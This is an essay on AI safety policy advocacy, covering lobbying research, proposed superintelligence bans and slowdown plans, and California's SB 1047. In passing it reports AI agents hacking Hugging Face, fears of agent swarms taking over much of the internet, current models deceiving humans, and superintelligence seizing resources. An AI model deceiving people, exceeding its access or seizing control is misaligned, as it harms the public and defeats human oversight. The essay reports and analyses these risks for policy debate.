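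Finally, an advocate should know what a measure would cost. The Center for AI Policy estimated that its strict regime would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion, less than 1 percent of the industry's 2025 revenue. These figures come from the bill's supporters and do not include products that companies would delay or abandon. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. Still, a rough figure is much better than none. One of the center's founders strongly favored requiring developers to carry insurance, but the staff never settled the minimum amount, the deductible or the kinds of harm a policy would cover, so a legislator could not have known what the proposal would cost.

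Supporters of strong measures sometimes answer every question about cost by pointing to the size of the possible disaster. If a human life is worth $1 million, then a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, far more than any audit would cost. The multiplication is correct, but Sarma and colleagues object that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution, because almost any precaution might slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Nearly all the disagreement is about the 0.1 percent estimate, so advocates need to defend that number.

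### Measures that keep later choices open

Some measures are useful mainly because they prepare a government to act later. Sarma and colleagues' examples include technical experts inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. Officials will need to know what the newest models can do, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

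*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) connects this idea to an older planning method called "monitor and adapt." US defense planners, financial supervisors and Dutch flood engineers all use versions of it. They identify the abilities they would need across many possible futures, not just the most likely one, then build those abilities first and watch for signs that they need to do more. Some AI companies already make similar "if-then commitments," promising particular safeguards if tests find a particular dangerous ability. A government could do the same by setting up a testing body now and deciding in advance which test results would activate stronger powers.

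This approach has several advantages. Its supporters don't have to agree on when dangerous AI will arrive, and a mistake usually wastes some money without crippling an industry. A government that lacks experts and tests would also struggle to enforce stronger measures.

Such measures may be too weak. A government can have excellent information about a dangerous model and still do nothing, as the US testing center's recent history suggests. Sarma and colleagues propose some signs that should make officials revise their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects that take people several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But they admit that AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, without any dramatic change in policy. Signs like these will do little unless someone has a legal duty to act on them.

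The measures may also come too late. Sarma and colleagues say that under the shortest credible forecasts, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. AP reported in December that frontier models were already solving complex problems independently and writing their own internal code, which makes this worry harder to dismiss than when their report came out. To address it, Sarma and colleagues say governments should start at once and favor measures they can finish quickly. That helps, but it means giving up some of the slower investments that made the approach attractive.

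A reader who replied to the forum post compared a moderate and a drastic strategy using example numbers. If there is an 80 percent chance that progress will be gradual, and the moderate strategy has a 50 percent chance of working in that case and none if progress is sudden, its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. A drastic strategy with a 5 percent chance of working in either case would be better only if the chance of gradual progress were below 10 percent. The reader was answering the post's author, who had doubted that progress could stay gradual once AI outdid people at hacking, and who saw little use in a few extra months. They disagreed mainly about AI, so political strategy could not have settled the dispute.

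### Can it pass?

Bills with sponsors from only one party will struggle in the next Congress, given the filibuster and Trump's veto. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, presents the plan behind the SAFE AI Act as bipartisan because Maloy is a Republican. By contrast, the three senators behind the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act are all Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Having one House Republican makes the SAFE AI Act harder to dismiss as a Democratic project, but Democrats would still be four votes short in the Senate.

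An advocate should also find out who will organize against a proposal. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, by the Center for AI Policy's count. Most of them worked on other subjects and would have been employed even without any safety bills, so a company can assign them to fight a new proposal at little extra cost. Keeping the proposal quiet is unlikely to prevent this opposition. Sometimes a bill gets past opponents by giving them something they want. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. None of the three bills now before Congress overrides stronger state laws, which may make them better laws but leaves them with less to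 offer the industry.

Allies can create obstacles too. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, had left open the possibility of a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues reported that some incoming Democratic committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their authority. A proposal that takes work away from a powerful chair may fail even if the chair agrees with its purpose.

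Whether a proposal can pass also depends on timing. A policy window can open for reasons that have little to do with an advocate's work. In November, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset strengthened a campaign for tighter chip controls, just as Congress was finishing its annual defense bill. Windows can also close without warning. In the summer of 2001, Congress was seriously considering a bill of rights for medical patients. After the attacks of September 11, it turned to other matters, and the bill died through no fault of its advocates.

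Advocates can't choose when governments will be willing to act, so they have to prepare in advance. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone, who advises the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, recommends developing blueprints for rules that have no chance today but might pass once politicians become more worried. She wrote when enthusiasm for AI safety was low, and the events of 2026 make her advice look better.

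#### Orphaned policies

In 2025 the Center for AI Policy's executive director complained that most such blueprints did not exist. He listed eleven "orphaned policies," his term for good ideas that nobody drafts or promotes. Researchers had described these ideas in papers and then moved on, apparently expecting someone in government to do the rest. But an aide who has to choose between policy options and invent the details will usually work on something easier instead.

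One of his examples was an antitrust waiver. Competing companies may fear prosecution if they meet to agree on safety standards, so a legal institute proposed in 2021 that the government promise not to prosecute them. Four years later, as far as he knew, nobody had written the letter for an official to sign. He also knew of no one who had drafted strict liability laws that every state could adopt.

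He wanted researchers to draft actual bills, letters and contracts, which can be only a few pages long. Failing that, they should name the agency, the number of staff and the budget. Congress employs lawyers to tidy the wording, so small errors don't matter much. He also thought drafting improved the ideas, because an author who has to name the agency in charge soon discovers whether that agency wants the job.

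There is a good case for this, but an idea may lack advocates because it is not very good. By the director's own account, companies were not very afraid of antitrust prosecution, and some may have used it as an excuse. If so, the waiver would remove the excuse and might change little else. Draft text can also hide an unsolved problem. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips within six months of passage. The Center for AI Policy endorsed it while admitting that it was unclear how the verification would work.

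Companies also draft bills. Anthropic's bill uses language from California's laws and would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. If there is a chance to pass a law and safety groups have no draft of their own, legislators may well start from a company's.

### What lobbying research has found

Advocates tend to learn from famous campaigns, which are rarely typical. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, tried to find out what normally happens. They sampled organizations from federal lobbying records, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The answers yielded 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and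 followed each issue for about four years.

Policy stayed the same on nearly seven in ten issues during the first two-year Congress and was still unchanged on about six in ten after four years. By then, more than twice as many issues had seen significant change as modest change.

Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 percent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 percent. Neither figure differs reliably from chance. Baumgartner and colleagues concluded that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, partly because rich organizations often had rich opponents and often had poor allies, who won or lost with them.

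These results don't show that money is useless. The existing policy may already reflect decades of lobbying by wealthy groups, and the study predates super PACs and undercounted court cases and technical rules made by agencies. The common summary that 60 percent of campaigns failed is also slightly misleading, because lobbyists who want to block a bill succeed when nothing changes. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a think tank, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same data. Change became more common with time, so a longer study might have found that most campaigns for change eventually got something, which would make patience look more worthwhile.

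Across the 98 issues, modest changes did not outnumber large ones. They should have if small requests were generally much easier to win, as many advocates assume. This is only weak evidence for making ambitious requests, because none of the issues resembled a worldwide ban on a technology and people may rarely bother to lobby for small adjustments. But it should make advocates less confident that trimming a bill will get it passed.

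In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them. A legislator who wants progress on an issue has to spend staff time on it, which leaves less for everything else the office wants to do. A lobbyist who drafts amendments, explains the subject and counts votes lets the legislator get more done with the same effort. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies. If lobbying worked by persuasion or by trading donations for votes, they should concentrate on the undecided.

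A legislator's office usually has to put in its own work to use a lobbyist's help, so the help draws the office's effort toward the shared cause. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, in which a donor adds money only as the recipient spends its own. A finished speech that the legislator was going to give anyway is an exception, because the staff can spend much of the saved time on other issues, such as farming or schools. The theory predicts that lobbyists will give the most help to their strongest allies, especially those with real control over the agenda, such as committee leaders, because help is wasted on opponents and possibly on undecided members. It also explains why legislators make time for nonprofit groups that have no campaign money to offer.

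The theory fits patterns that earlier researchers had found, but Hall and Deardorff left most of its predictions for others to test. It is also less useful on a new subject, where a cause may have hardly any allies to help. For example, somebody had to persuade the first few legislators that AI could be dangerous. Once a bill has a committed sponsor, the theory suggests asking for something the sponsor already wants and then doing much of the work.

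Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran experiments, which are rare in this field. They worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and randomly chose which legislators would receive information on which bills. Then they checked whether those legislators were more likely to support the bills in public.

| Experiment | How the lobbyist gave the information | Sign of support | Without it | With it |
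|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Southern state, 81 legislators | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsoring a veterans' bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 2016, Northern state, 210 legislators | College lobbyist, by email | Tweeting support for an education program | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 2017, Northern state, 206 legislators | College lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting support for an education program | 3.4% | 2.4% |
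| 2018, Northern state, 196 legislators | Trade association president, by email | Tweeting support for student aid | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. In the first experiment, a member of the legislature's staff gave the same kind of briefing to other legislators, and 26.7 percent of those cases ended in cosponsorship. Camp and colleagues took this as a sign that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists, but the staff member had by chance been given more of the popular bills. Adjusting for this shrank the gain to 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily have been luck.

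The experiments were narrow in scope. Three of the four used written messages and measured their effect by counting tweets, and all four concerned bills whose content was largely settled. Other studies that Camp and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, lobbying raised public support by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took a legislator's aide to dinner. In another, phone calls from an interest group had no effect, though calls from constituents may have helped.

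Hall and Deardorff would probably have expected little from these lobbyists, who were sending information about finished bills to nearly everyone. If their theory is right, advocates should achieve more by helping a willing sponsor early, before the bill is written, than by sending a good summary to 200 offices the week before a vote.

### An invented comparison

To combine the two estimates, we can multiply the benefit of the law by how much the campaign raises its chance of passing. An extra campaigner therefore adds almost no value to a bill that will pass anyway. All the figures below are invented. The benefit of a reporting law is set at 1, and the benefits of the other laws are multiples of it.

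| Ask | Added chance of passage | Benefit if passed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Audit law | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Ban | 0.005 | 50 | 0.25 |

The audit law comes out ahead. But if the ban campaign adds only a 0.001 chance of passage, the ban's value falls to 0.05 and it drops to last place. If the campaign adds 0.01, the ban's value rises to 0.50 and it easily ranks first. The ban overtakes the audit law at 0.0064, so the advocate would have to know whether the true figure is closer to 0.005 or 0.007.

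Nobody can know that, because a study of 98 issues is too small to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a hundred, and there have not been thousands of similar campaigns to count. The ranking therefore depends on the number that advocates know least about, and a ban's score of 0.25 is mostly a guess. The benefit of 50 is a guess too, though people can at least base it on arguments about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

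The sum should also include the effect on later requests. Suppose that running the reporting campaign, whether or not it succeeds, builds relationships that raise the chance of a later audit law by 5 percentage points. That adds 0.05 × 4, or 0.20, and brings the reporting law's total to 0.40, ahead of the audit law. A ban campaign could lower or raise the chance of a later audit law. If it makes officials regard its supporters as extremists and lowers that chance by 3 points, the ban's total falls from 0.25 to 0.13. If it makes audits look moderate and raises the chance by 3 points, the total rises to 0.37. Advocates argue bitterly about which of these happens, and the figures here are invented, so they aren't evidence for either side.

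The calculation also leaves out several things. A bill may change before it passes, as SB 53 did when it lost its audit requirement. A bad law could do net harm by blocking a better one for years. The three laws affect each other, since an audit law would make a reporting law less necessary or, if auditors used the reports, more useful. The cost of each campaign and the work of other groups matter too. If five groups are already working on audits, a sixth may add very little, and a reporting bill with no supporters could be the better choice even though its score is lower.

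The exercise is still worth an hour of an advocate's time. Two people who disagree about a ban can find out whether they disagree about its benefit, its chance of passing or its effect on other bills, and evidence will help resolve only some of those disagreements. The exercise can also show that a favorite proposal ranks first only with estimates its supporter would be embarrassed to write down.

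### Sharing a goal, or pretending to

A proposal is much easier to pass if it also achieves something officials already want. Whittlestone gives three examples. AI-assisted vaccine development could protect people against engineered diseases and would appeal to politicians who care about innovation. Government testing of AI helps officials spot useful technologies and foreign threats as well as dangers. Preparing for AI-driven attacks on power grids and hospitals makes sense even to someone who thinks talk of human extinction is absurd. Whittlestone insists that such proposals must "genuinely" serve both purposes, and warns against introducing safety measures under false pretenses.

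The forum post argues that hiding the main purpose is also bad strategy. If officials adopt a rule only to stop terrorists from using AI to make weapons, they will think the job is finished when developers can filter out the dangerous biology. An advocate who wanted the rule because they feared losing control of AI must then win back the officials' attention, explain a danger never mentioned before, and persuade them to reopen a settled law. By then, the officials may also have learned that the advocate misled them. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress, and that lesser deception also does damage.

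One reply to the post defended imperfect rules adopted for other reasons, arguing that they establish AI as an industry that needs oversight. That defense is reasonable, and advocates can accept it without hiding anything. They do not have to open every meeting by talking about extinction. An advocate can talk mostly about hospital cybersecurity with an official who is interested in it, provided that the advocate believes the measure will help hospitals and answers honestly when asked what else it is for.

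An argument becomes pretense when the advocate would drop it as soon as it stopped being useful. Data centers will tempt people to do this. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that voters approved more than 40 local measures restricting data centers. Someone who wants to slow AI down could campaign about electricity bills without caring about them. If the developer then offered to pay for the data center's power, that campaigner would have to invent a new complaint. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, centered his campaign on opposing local data centers but also called for a pause in AI development, so voters could judge both positions.

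## Asking for a ban, a slowdown or smaller steps

Advocates who agree that superintelligence could kill everyone ask governments for different things. Some want a ban. Others, including the heads of several frontier developers, want to slow AI down without stopping it. A third group works for modest laws and hopes to build on them later. The groups disagree partly about AI and partly about how officials react to a very large request. Researchers have run experiments that are relevant to the second question, but none concerned AI.

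### Ban it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can reliably choose what goals a system ends up with. In their view, a superintelligence with its own goals would have uses for the energy and materials people need, and would be able to take them. If they are right, it makes no difference which company or country builds one first. They want a treaty under which inspectors monitor the world's advanced AI chips. They suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision, and that governments should be willing to destroy a data center operating in violation of the treaty.

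People can support a ban with much less certainty than that. Under the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, the ban would end once scientists and the public were satisfied, so a signer only has to believe that nobody has yet shown superintelligence to be safe. This attracted people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The AI Safety Newsletter called the signers a bipartisan coalition.

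ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, turns the demand for a ban into draft laws. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

### Slow it down

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published "Pacing the Frontier," a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably made the letter easier to sign. It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 a few days later.

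The signers believe that no company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains this with a standard problem from game theory. Every lab might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But a lab that slows down alone falls behind, and one that keeps going while the others slow down gains a lead. So each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, unless someone can make them all slow down together.

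Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce that danger.

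Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on the pace of progress agreed among democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects enormous benefits from it, and thinks companies can build it safely.

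Other company leaders quickly supported the September essay. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." But neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Trump rejected a slowdown. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI, Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

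Amodei says that Anthropic builds frontier models partly so that its safety practices will spread to competitors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this also encourages competitors to build superintelligence, and that the practices are still badly inadequate. If he is right, a somewhat slower race led by careful companies could still end in disaster.

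### Start small

Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, works on the theory that modest laws build a government's ability to act and set precedents for stronger ones. A state that collects incident reports needs somebody to read them, and that person learns how developers work. Amending an existing law is also easier than writing a new one during an emergency. Newsom's November plan somewhat supports this theory because it would tighten a reporting rule California already had.

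People who hold this view may still think the danger is large. But a modest law is a preparatory measure, so it helps only if there is time to pass a stronger one.

### What the ban bills would do

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Two weeks earlier, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had presented a British bill that ControlAI wrote with help from a parliamentary lawyer. The table compares the American bill with ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ from the version Sobel presented.

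| | Sanders and Casar | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | AI that could seriously damage UK security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
| Other restrictions | Pause on advanced systems; ban on systems with certain "precursor" traits | Ban on automating AI research; compulsory precautions against improving dangerous skills |
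| Maximum penalty for a person | 20 years in prison | Life in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | Dissolution | £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| Duty abroad | Pursue agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere | Seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial meetings twice a year |

Developers would feel the American bill's pause before its other provisions. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause covers systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, starts at once, and ends when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The EU uses the same threshold to decide which models need extra testing, while the bill would stop development of any model that reaches it.

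Tying the end of the pause to staffing and rules gives a lot of power to whoever controls the new department. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by filling the jobs quickly and issuing weak rules. A Senate that liked it could refuse to confirm the department's leaders, so a temporary pause might last for years.

After the pause, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the company would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. The bill would separately ban systems with precursor traits, which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. Tom's Guide's *A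 new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers if they recklessly break the law, and to people outside companies who do the same.

ControlAI's draft does not include a pause, but its rules on precursors would affect much of the ordinary work at AI companies. Clause 14 makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research, and clause 18 sets the same penalties as for building superintelligence, up to life in prison. A developer could still use AI in research if a person approved the goals, designs and methods before each major stage. Clause 8 presumes that there was a substantial risk of creating superintelligence if a developer's work materially improves an AI's ability to hack, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money or develop dangerous technology. A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer had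 ignored that risk or gone ahead unreasonably. Under clause 7, a developer charged with deliberately working toward superintelligence could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary code as a defense.

The British Home Secretary could also send inspectors to test a model with the company's staff barred from watching, and could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, with the option to renew the order, even if the company had broken no rule. After a conviction, a court would normally order the model's weights destroyed. The draft still contains a few small errors. For example, clause 20 sets the penalty for an offense under clause 13(7), but the offense is in 13(9).

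#### Prospects

Neither bill is likely to pass soon. The American bill was still in committee in early November and will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Sanders and Casar said it should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats won both, but without enough votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in."

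Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the American bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). But many Democrats prefer the less drastic bills now in Congress.

In Britain, Sobel introduced his proposal as a private member's bill, which comes from an individual legislator instead of the government. Such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. The government will not support Sobel's bill, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Sobel also supports a smaller measure, an amendment giving ministers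 an AI kill switch. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment could put the first definition of superintelligence into law.

### Does a feasible request mislead officials?

Supporters of a ban often argue that officials judge how serious a danger is by how much advocates ask for. An advocate who warns that AI might kill everyone and then asks for incident reports sounds as if they don't believe their own warning. Officials may reasonably conclude that the problem is minor, or that the reports will solve it.

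Amodei worries more about advocates asking for too much. In a January 2026 essay, he criticized people who had used language that sounded religious or like science fiction and had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Mowshowitz answered in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that such criticism discourages people from speaking plainly about a danger Amodei considers serious. The two complaints are compatible. Some campaigners do sound religious, and listeners can easily use that as a reason to ignore a correct argument.

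Asking only for what seems feasible can also make it harder to find out what is feasible. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. If every company is waiting for the others and nobody asks officials to coordinate them, a slowdown will look impossible even though several of the main participants have said they would accept one.

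Still, advocates can make a small request without misleading officials, as long as they don't imply that it would be enough or keep quiet about the danger that worries them most. They can say, for example, that a reporting law would not prevent a catastrophe but would help the government see one coming. Mowshowitz did something similar in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, where he strongly endorsed the July letter's request for tools and added that he would go somewhat further.

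Advocates have a duty to be candid about large requests too. The bills to ban superintelligence would restrict work that companies are doing today, though news reports often make a ban sound painless by describing the technology as hypothetical. An official who learns about the restrictions from an industry lobbyist may feel deceived. Trump has also ordered that "super intelligence" replace "artificial intelligence" in federal documents, so officials in some offices may now take a request to ban superintelligence as a request to ban AI.

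### Do radicals help moderates?

Sociologists call the extreme wing of a movement its radical flank. The result of the previous section's calculation, which used made-up numbers, depended heavily on whether a radical flank discredits moderate requests or makes them look reasonable.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, tested how a radical faction affects support for moderates in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another faction in the same movement, and the researchers varied only how radical the other faction was. When that faction used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more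 and supported them more. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

Most people who want to ban superintelligence have a radical agenda but use ordinary tactics, such as writing bills, collecting signatures and meeting legislators. The experiments therefore give little support to the popular argument that demanding a ban makes audits look moderate, though they also give no sign that demanding one hurts. They don't justify destructive protest either. In an earlier paper, *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest actions reduced support for the movements that used them.

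For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. That pattern fits a radical flank effect, but the researchers could not randomly assign who heard about the protests. A United Nations climate conference opened in the same week, which may also have improved people's opinion of environmental groups.

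There are several reasons to expect a different result in a legislature. The effect in the experiments arose because participants came to see the moderates as more like themselves. A legislator also has to think about party leaders, donors and the next election, and may support a group's aims without voting for its bill. Britons already knew Friends of the Earth, but an aide who can't tell Encode from ControlAI has no moderate group to compare with the radical one, and may just conclude that AI safety people want to ban AI.

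A few events in AI politics hint at the effect. When Sanders and Casar introduced their ban bill, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary," according to Roll Call. The bill let him present his group as moderate, although three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable AI deal between Trump and Xi, which is also a big request. The British government's interest in narrower measures is also consistent with the effect, but ministers might have been considering them anyway. Nobody has yet shown that a demand for a ban changed a legislator's vote on anything else.

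### Definition, enforcement and foreign competitors

Critics say that nobody can ban something they can't define. The sponsors of the American bill, Sanders and Casar, seem to have had trouble defining superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their September 3 summary of the plan, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models arguably fit that description. By September 23, the definition required a system to exceed people across most domains, which is narrower but could still include a commercial model fairly soon.

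The test in ControlAI's draft is whether a system could overpower the state, not how it compares with human intelligence. That is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test for it by building the system and watching. The draft therefore restricts precursor abilities, which are hard to separate from useful ones. For example, a model that gets better at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. The American ban on systems that can deceive humans has a similar problem, because current models sometimes deceive humans already.

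Supporters can reply that laws often rely on imperfect definitions and let regulators refine them. ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to explain how each precaution reduces a particular risk, show that it restricts no more than necessary, and review the reasoning every six months. That is a serious answer, but much of the ban's content would then depend on decisions made after Parliament had voted.

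Enforcement is easiest while frontier training needs huge data centers. Under ControlAI's draft, designated suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it and how much, and any supplier would have to report suspected crimes. Even so, the American threshold leaves inspectors little time. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster just large enough to need reporting under Biden's order could reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours, so inspectors would have to know about a large cluster before a forbidden training run began.

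Automated research is harder to police because it happens inside a company. Managers could satisfy the British rule on paper by approving hundreds of AI-written plans a day. ControlAI relies partly on whistleblowers to expose this, and its draft would give them anonymous reporting channels and immunity if they acted in good faith.

The objection about foreign competitors has the most influence in Washington. Trump argues that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that America leads. On that view, a ban in one country lets another get the technology first. The objection applies especially to the British bill, because clause 38 excludes work done wholly abroad and most of the leading developers are American.

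Both bills would require their governments to seek international agreements, and Sanders and Casar would also use export controls to keep the necessary hardware from other countries. Supporters of the bills add that no country wins a race to build something it can't control. Britain could not stop superintelligence alone, but Sobel wants ministers to use its 2027 G20 presidency to start talks. The critics are right that none of this guarantees China's cooperation. Amodei's third step has the same weakness, although the White House has at least agreed with China on an AI incident hotline. A ban would risk more if the talks failed, because a country that had stopped work would have to decide whether to start again.

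### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Critics had made the same charge against licensing proposals in 2023. Sanders similarly objects to "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" writing their own rules. The *Global Times* accused Amodei of seeking a regulatory monopoly.

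They have some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the first essay appeared. Costly rules usually favor rich companies, and a compulsory wait between models could also make it harder for a competitor to overtake the leader. Amodei also wants companies to coordinate on limits to the rate of progress, and he acknowledges that legal obstacles mean some forms of coordination would need government support. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less.

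But the speed limits would also bind Anthropic, probably sooner than most of its competitors. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei describes his principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state laws. A company that only wanted to protect itself would normally prefer one weak national rule. Anthropic's own draft bill would override some state rules, however, so its record on preemption is mixed.

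A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still reduce the danger. Advocates who support Amodei's plan can check for regulatory capture by asking who would control the details. In his first step, companies commit to giving evaluators access, and Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators. A law that let a public agency choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on developers would keep most of the safety benefit and remove one of the easiest ways for a company to influence its own inspection.

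## Writing and bargaining over a bill: California, New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied much of their frontier AI laws from California's SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. His first, SB 1047, would have given California far more power over AI developers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The texts of all these bills are public, so anyone can compare what advocates asked for with what they traded away and later got back.

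### What SB 1047 would have done

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 to attract backers and introduced the full bill in February 2024. Its outside sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, the nonprofit mainly wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The bill included the cluster along with the safety rules, although the cluster would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

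The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached Newsom, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, publish a safety plan and be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

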